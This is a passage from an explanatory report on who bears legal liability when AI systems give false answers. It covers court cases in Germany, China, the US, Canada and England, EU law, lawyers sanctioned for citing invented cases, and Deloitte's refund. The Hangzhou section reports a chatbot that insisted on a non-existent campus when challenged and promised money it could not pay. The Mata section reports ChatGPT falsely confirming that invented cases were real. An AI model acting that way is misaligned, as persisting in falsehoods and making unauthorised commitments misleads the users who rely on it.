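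The 73% figure assumes that the AI's fault belongs to the deployer. A participant who only scaled up everyone else's share would also count toward it, and allowing for such scaling lowers the figure to 27%. Real jurors would also hear evidence and deliberate together. Still, the results suggest that leaving the question to intuition would sometimes put part of the loss on the person harmed.

There are arguments for making the deployer take on the AI's share. An employer generally answers for its employees' mistakes at work, and a company should not escape that responsibility by replacing an employee with a model. If the AI is treated as a product instead, the company can insure against the harm and spread the cost across its customers. Nguyen and colleagues propose that negligent deployers and users each be liable for the victim's full damages, so that the victim is still compensated if the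 user cannot pay. This would not help when jurors shift the blame to the victim alone, as they did in 24% of the judgements that had blamed the AI.

### Do professionals accept the duty?

Professionals have more control than bystanders. A lawyer chooses to use a chatbot, knows that it can invent cases, charges for her judgement and already answers for a junior colleague's mistakes. If she files a document without looking up its citations, she has enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias describes the traditional basis for this view, which is that a person who operates a machine according to the maker's instructions signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down his house while using an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

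This kind of acceptance depends on knowing how the product behaves. A candle's risks are familiar, but no manual lists the questions a language model will answer wrongly. The lawyer can read a general warning that it "can make mistakes" and still not know where to look for them. It is fair to expect her to check citations, because invented ones are a well-known problem and she can find them, but less fair to expect her to detect a subtle error in a summary of 10,000 documents she was never given time to read.

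The checker also needs to be free to reject the output. An employer may require staff to use a model and set targets on the assumption that they will approve most of what it produces. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) studied how people's sense of responsibility changes when they have no real choice. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose how to handle ten emergencies. An AI system offered them all six possible actions or only four, two or one, and they could also reject everything it offered. After a crash, people offered only one action felt less responsible than the others, while those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six.

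The experiment measured feelings, and people can feel blameless when they are not. But it supports distinguishing a real decision from a formality. Faas and colleagues argue that responsibility requires understanding the situation and being able to change the outcome. They warn that designers could offer meaningless choices to make a supervisor appear responsible. They also found that restricting the options improved decisions only when a single action remained, which left the human almost nothing to decide.

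Requiring an expert to check everything can also defeat the purpose of using a machine. Matthias considers a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. He points out that nobody would need the system if an expert could review every diagnosis. A clinic without such an expert cannot rely on professional acceptance, because its staff lack the expertise to catch the errors. The developer and the health authority would have to establish beforehand that the system is accurate enough to use without a specialist, and accept responsibility for any remaining errors.

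## What courts, laws and professions require

Who should have checked a language model's answer, and whether a warning helps, depends on the rules for the claim before the court. That claim might involve defamation, bad advice to a customer or an invented case in a lawyer's brief, and no legal system has a single rule about checking that covers them all.

### Google's answer about two German publishers

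In January 2026, Google's autocomplete was suggesting the German word for "scam" to people who typed in the name of Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop. On 20 January, a search using the suggestion produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, advised readers not to pay unjustified demands, and falsely connected the company to other firms. The first source it linked to was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

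The publishing house and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

The two companies went to the Munich Regional Court I. On 28 May, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed statements or be fined up to €250,000 for each violation (LG München I, 2026). Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual.

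German law distinguishes between a company that makes an unlawful statement and one that only helps to spread someone else's. The Federal Court of Justice put search engines in the second group in 2018. A search engine has to act only when somebody points out a violation that is obvious at first glance, because it could not check every page before listing it. Google argued that this rule also covered its overviews.

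The Munich court disagreed, mainly because the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The overview also had its own wording, structure and advice to readers. Google could have compared the text with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The 2018 ruling had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but the Munich court pointed out that people can use the internet without AI summaries. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue over the invented connection, since no website had made it.

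Google also argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused because readers could disprove it through further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper front pages, because many people read nothing else. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Pew found that users seldom click on the sources in AI summaries, which supports the court's view of how people read.

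### How much checking the Munich ruling requires

The ruling requires Google to compare an overview with its sources once it receives a complaint. The court refused to limit this duty to obvious violations, as the 2018 rule does for search results. Google does not have to check every overview before showing it. The court left open whether the duty begins only when somebody complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

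That comparison tests faithfulness. It would have exposed the invented connection, but it would miss a false accusation that the overview had copied accurately from a web page, and Google could still lose a case over one. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court required Google to prove the factual claims that damaged the publishers' reputation. Google offered customer reviews as evidence, but these described poor service, and the review sites had not verified them. The publishers lost on one less damaging claim, that they worked with a debt collection agency, because they had to prove it false and did not.

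The court accepted that "dubious business practices" was an opinion, which German law normally protects even when it is unreasonable, but this did not help Google either. The opinion rested on the false connection to other firms. The court also gave it less weight as free speech because an algorithm had produced it and nobody at Google had formed the view it expressed.

By the time of the hearing, a newer version of Google's overview included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm, but the court still considered an injunction necessary. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the system might generate similar text again at any time. Deleting a web page removes its text for good, but developers can't be sure that a model will never repeat a sentence.

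Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*), so the ruling was not yet final. The ruling also concerned interim relief, which courts decide faster and on less complete evidence than they would have at a full trial.

The outcomes of other German cases have depended on what the overview said and which legal claim was brought. On 1 June 2026, the Berlin Regional Court II rejected a perfume maker's trademark claim over AI Overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products. According to SKW Schwarz, the court found that the overviews matched the search results, that each statement had a link, and that users would not take the text for Google's own advertising. A trademark claim depends on whether a company uses a name to promote its own goods, so the court did not have to decide who would be responsible for a false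 accusation. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false.

### Courts that require fault

In Hangzhou, China, a man named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university in 2025. The chatbot described a campus that did not exist, repeated the claim when he objected, and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he showed it information from the university's website, and it suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

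The judgment is not public, but lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarise the court's account in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court found that the offer of money was not binding, because an AI system cannot make legal commitments and the company had not used it to make one. It also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on such a promise, because a model's output is uncertain.

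The false campus also raised the question of whether the chatbot was a product, because under Chinese law a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. The court classified the chatbot as a service because a model's answers have no standard, stable quality that anyone could inspect. Liang therefore had to show that the company was at fault. The court added that liability without fault would burden developers too heavily and hold back innovation.

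What a developer must do to avoid fault depends on the type of content. It must screen strictly for illegal material. For ordinary factual errors, Chinese rules require effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be right, and the court considered it technically impossible to review the answers to every possible question. The developer must use safeguards that at least match the market average and tell users prominently that answers may be wrong. When a question affects someone's safety or property, the developer must also give a specific warning at the right moment. Medical and psychological services must also meet a higher technical standard.

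It was enough that the company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and showed it had several layers of safeguards. In the experiments described earlier, general warnings changed people's decisions little or not at all in some settings, so a developer can get legal credit for a notice that prevents few errors. The "average level of the market" is also a modest standard, because it does not require a developer to do better if all its competitors are careless.

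Walters v. OpenAI ended similarly in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The court gave several reasons, any of which would have been enough. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings and his own experience. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, worked out within about an hour and a half that the summary was wrong, and never published it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, because the company had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about the rest. As a public figure, Walters also had to show that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, and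 he couldn't. He also hadn't suffered any loss for which he could recover damages.

### Why the results differ

| | Munich, 2026 | Hangzhou, 2025 | Georgia, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Publishers described in the answer | The user who asked | A man described in the answer |
| What the claimant wanted | An order to stop | Money | Money |
| Did the claimant have to show fault? | No | Yes | Yes |
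| Who read the answer | Any member of the public who made the search | The claimant, who disputed it | One journalist, who disproved it |
| Warnings | None in the overview itself | Prominent, and counted for the developer | Prominent, and counted for the developer |
| Result | Developer lost on most points | Developer won | Developer won |

Much of the difference comes from the remedy sought. The Munich publishers wanted Google to stop, and German law allows that kind of order without proof of carelessness. Damages for a past error are a heavier consequence, so courts usually ask first whether the defendant could and should have prevented it. If the publishers had sued for lost sales, they would also have had to show fault, and Google's slow response to their complaints might have been their best evidence.

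The effect of a warning also depends on who brings the claim. A user who reads one can check the answer or ignore it, but a publisher is protected only if its customers heed the warning on their screens. In a defamation case, a court therefore has to ask what readers believed. The Georgia case involved one reader, who didn't believe the output, while Google's overview was available to everyone who made the search.

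The Munich court ruled against Google partly because the overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so it did not decide whether a prominent warning in the first line would have changed the outcome. Its comment about the feature's usefulness suggests that it would have doubted such a warning was enough, because Google offers the overview as an answer that saves people from reading the sources.

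Chinese courts have also held a developer responsible for harm to somebody else. The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court ruled on appeal that an AI provider was liable for false information that damaged a person's reputation, though it did not impose strict liability, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026). The OECD incident report *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes what may be the same dispute, in which Baidu was held liable after its search assistant falsely stated that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison. The explanation fits these rulings better than a simple contrast between strict Germany and lenient China does, because Liang lost nothing, whereas a lawyer with an invented criminal record can lose clients.

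### Companies that answer customers through a chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares for travel to his grandmother's funeral. It replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days, but the reply linked to a page explaining that the airline does not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund, and he took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

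In February 2024, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline had a duty to Moffatt to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and had not done so. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, since the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

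Air Canada also argued that the correct page was one click away. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not. The Munich court took a similar view of links, although the claims were different. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but did not produce them, so the tribunal never considered whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have worked.

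The tribunal had no information about how the chatbot worked, and in 2022 it may not have been a large language model. That makes little difference to the reasoning, because a company has to take care over the information it publishes about its own fares, whatever software writes it. A German case supports the same point. In 2024, the Kiel Regional Court held the operator of a business-information website directly liable after its software automatically attached a notice to the wrong company, which made it look as if that company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator's choice to publish without human review did not excuse it.

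The chatbots that Moffatt and Liang used both promised money. Moffatt won because customers would expect to find an airline's refund policy on its website. Liang's chatbot was a general assistant for questions on any subject, and nobody would expect it to have authority to pay out its developer's money. A deployer therefore faces the most risk on the subjects it knows best. An airline can test its chatbot on a few hundred questions about fares and baggage, compare the answers with its own rules, and have the chatbot pass all other questions to a person. A warning that answers may be wrong would be a weak substitute for these steps.

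These decisions came from a small-claims tribunal and a regional court, so they do not bind courts elsewhere. A business that sends a wrong answer to another business may have a contract that divides the risk differently.

### European Union law

The EU AI Act regulates accuracy mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or certain medical devices. Their developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it, with the relevant metrics, in the instructions for use. They must also design the system so that a person can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so a hospital would not comply if it chose a nurse with no power to overrule the system.

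Most of these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, including the most detailed accuracy rules, until December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

An airline's baggage chatbot is not high-risk. Its developer mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. People don't learn from this how often the system is wrong. Since August 2025, companies that train general-purpose models have also had to tell the businesses that build on those models about their capabilities and limitations, which should help a deployer decide what to test.

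The Act also gives a person harmed by a false answer little direct help. LG München I declined to apply it because the provisions then in force only let the publishers complain to a market regulator and left their other rights unchanged. The court did, however, use the Act's definition of a "provider" when explaining why Google was responsible for its system's output.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for physical harm from products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU countries have to bring it into their national laws by that date. It expressly defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The Hangzhou court, applying Chinese law, decided that chatbots are not products. Under the directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage,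 but not that the developer was careless. A court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if the technology makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability.

However, people can claim under the directive only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data they did not use for work. Moffatt's lost refund, the harm to the Munich publishers' reputation, and a small business's penalty for missing a tax deadline would not qualify.

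It is also unclear how the directive treats a false statement by a chatbot. Its preamble excludes information as such, so a publisher is not liable under it for an error in an e-book. If a patient takes the wrong dose because a medical chatbot invented it, the developer could argue that the dose was information, like the error in the e-book. The patient could reply that the software was defective because it produced doses that nobody had checked. The patient's argument seems stronger for a product sold to give medical advice than for a general chatbot, where the developer would also point to its warnings about medical questions. Courts will have to settle this question, which matters more for harm caused by hallucinations than anything else in the directive.

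Data protection law applies when a false statement is about a living person. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR because they were companies. In 2024, the Austrian campaign group noyb complained to a regulator that ChatGPT had repeatedly got a public figure's birthday wrong and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. In 2025, noyb complained again on behalf of a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said he had murdered two of his children.

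The accuracy principle was written for records. If a database contains the wrong birthday for Mia Holdner, its owner can find the entry and change it, but a language model has no such entry. A developer can block answers about her or have the model look up the date, but blocking also stops the model from giving correct information. Noyb argues that technical difficulty is no excuse, and that a company that cannot produce accurate results about people should not use its system to produce data about them.

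### What a developer's terms can achieve

Developers' contracts make users responsible for checking output. Under OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, users must evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it, and should not treat it as their only source of factual information. A business customer who ignores these terms will find it hard to blame OpenAI for a mistake that a simple check would have caught.

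Such terms bind only the people who accept them. The Munich publishers had no contract with Google about what its overviews stated, and Moffatt had none with whichever company supplied Air Canada's chatbot. An airline that accepts a developer's terms takes on the duty to check the output, but accepting them does not pass that duty on to its passengers. The airline would need its own terms with them, and consumer law in many countries limits what those terms can exclude.

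The instruction is also vague, since users must decide how much review is "appropriate". It mainly determines who loses in a dispute.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers have much clearer duties, because a named person is responsible for every court filing. In Mata v. Avianca, an injury suit against an airline, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real. It replied that the case was real and could be found in the main legal databases, which he could have checked himself.

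In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after the lawyers filed court opinions invented by an AI tool. He also ordered them to write to each judge falsely named as an author of those opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for abandoning their duty to make sure their filings were accurate and for standing by the invented opinions after the court questioned them.

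The practice continued even after the case received worldwide publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. Many involve people representing themselves, who may have no access to a legal database. The count includes only errors that someone noticed and a judge mentioned, so it cannot show what share of filings contain invented cases.

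Penalties have grown since Mata. In May 2025, a court-appointed official in Lacey v. State Farm, a California insurance case, ordered two large law firms to pay about $31,000. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. He wrote that the brief had persuaded him to look up the cases, and that he had nearly relied on them in an order. One firm had used AI to produce an outline, which the other put into the brief without checking it. Each firm had reason to assume that the other had checked the citations, as in the teams of AI agents where nobody tested the finished program.

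In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama went further in Johnson v. Dunn, publicly reprimanding three lawyers, removing them from the case and referring the matter to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite. The growth of Charlotin's database supports her reasoning, but lawyers' use of AI has also grown, so the share of those using it who file invented cases could be falling even as the total rises.

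In June 2025, the English High Court dealt with two cases together, Ayinde v Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court said that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in their work, and that the same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. It listed possible consequences ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

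In October 2025, two US federal judges acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI to help draft court orders, which the judges had withdrawn because of errors. China's Supreme People's Court has issued opinions that allow AI to assist in court proceedings but keep humans responsible, according to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. The opinions also cover AI-fabricated evidence, and misconduct can lead to fines or detention.

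### How much review the professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most US states have adopted in some form, addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The advisory opinion states that the right amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and that relying on output without appropriate independent verification could breach a lawyer's duty of competence. It also states that managers must set clear policies and train their staff. Lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they spend checking output, but not for time the tool saved them.

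Under the opinion, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise a large number of long contracts need not necessarily read them all if she has already tested the tool on a smaller set, by reading those contracts herself and finding the summaries accurate. This makes it possible to review 10,000 documents, but a small test can easily miss rare errors. If a tool gets 1% of contracts wrong, a test on 50 of them has a 61% chance of finding no errors, and the tool would still get about 100 of the 10,000 wrong.

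A lawyer can accept that risk when sorting documents, and can reduce it by reading the most valuable contracts herself, but she can't accept it in a court filing. In its opinion, the ABA tells lawyers to review AI output, including citations, before submitting it. A brief usually has few enough citations that she can look up and read every case.

In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority issued guidance on human review on 12 June 2026. A year earlier, the High Court had found that existing guidance on AI was not enough by itself and called on those who lead and regulate the profession to take more practical measures.

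### A consultant's refund

Most professionals do not appear before judges, so nobody has to read their sources. In 2025, the Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed references to nonexistent works, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

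Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model for part of the work, and agreed in October 2025 to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. Even if that is true, invented references leave readers unable to tell which findings were based on evidence. Deloitte had been paid to check the evidence, and the department had accepted and published the report, but the errors came to light because an outside reader happened to know the field.
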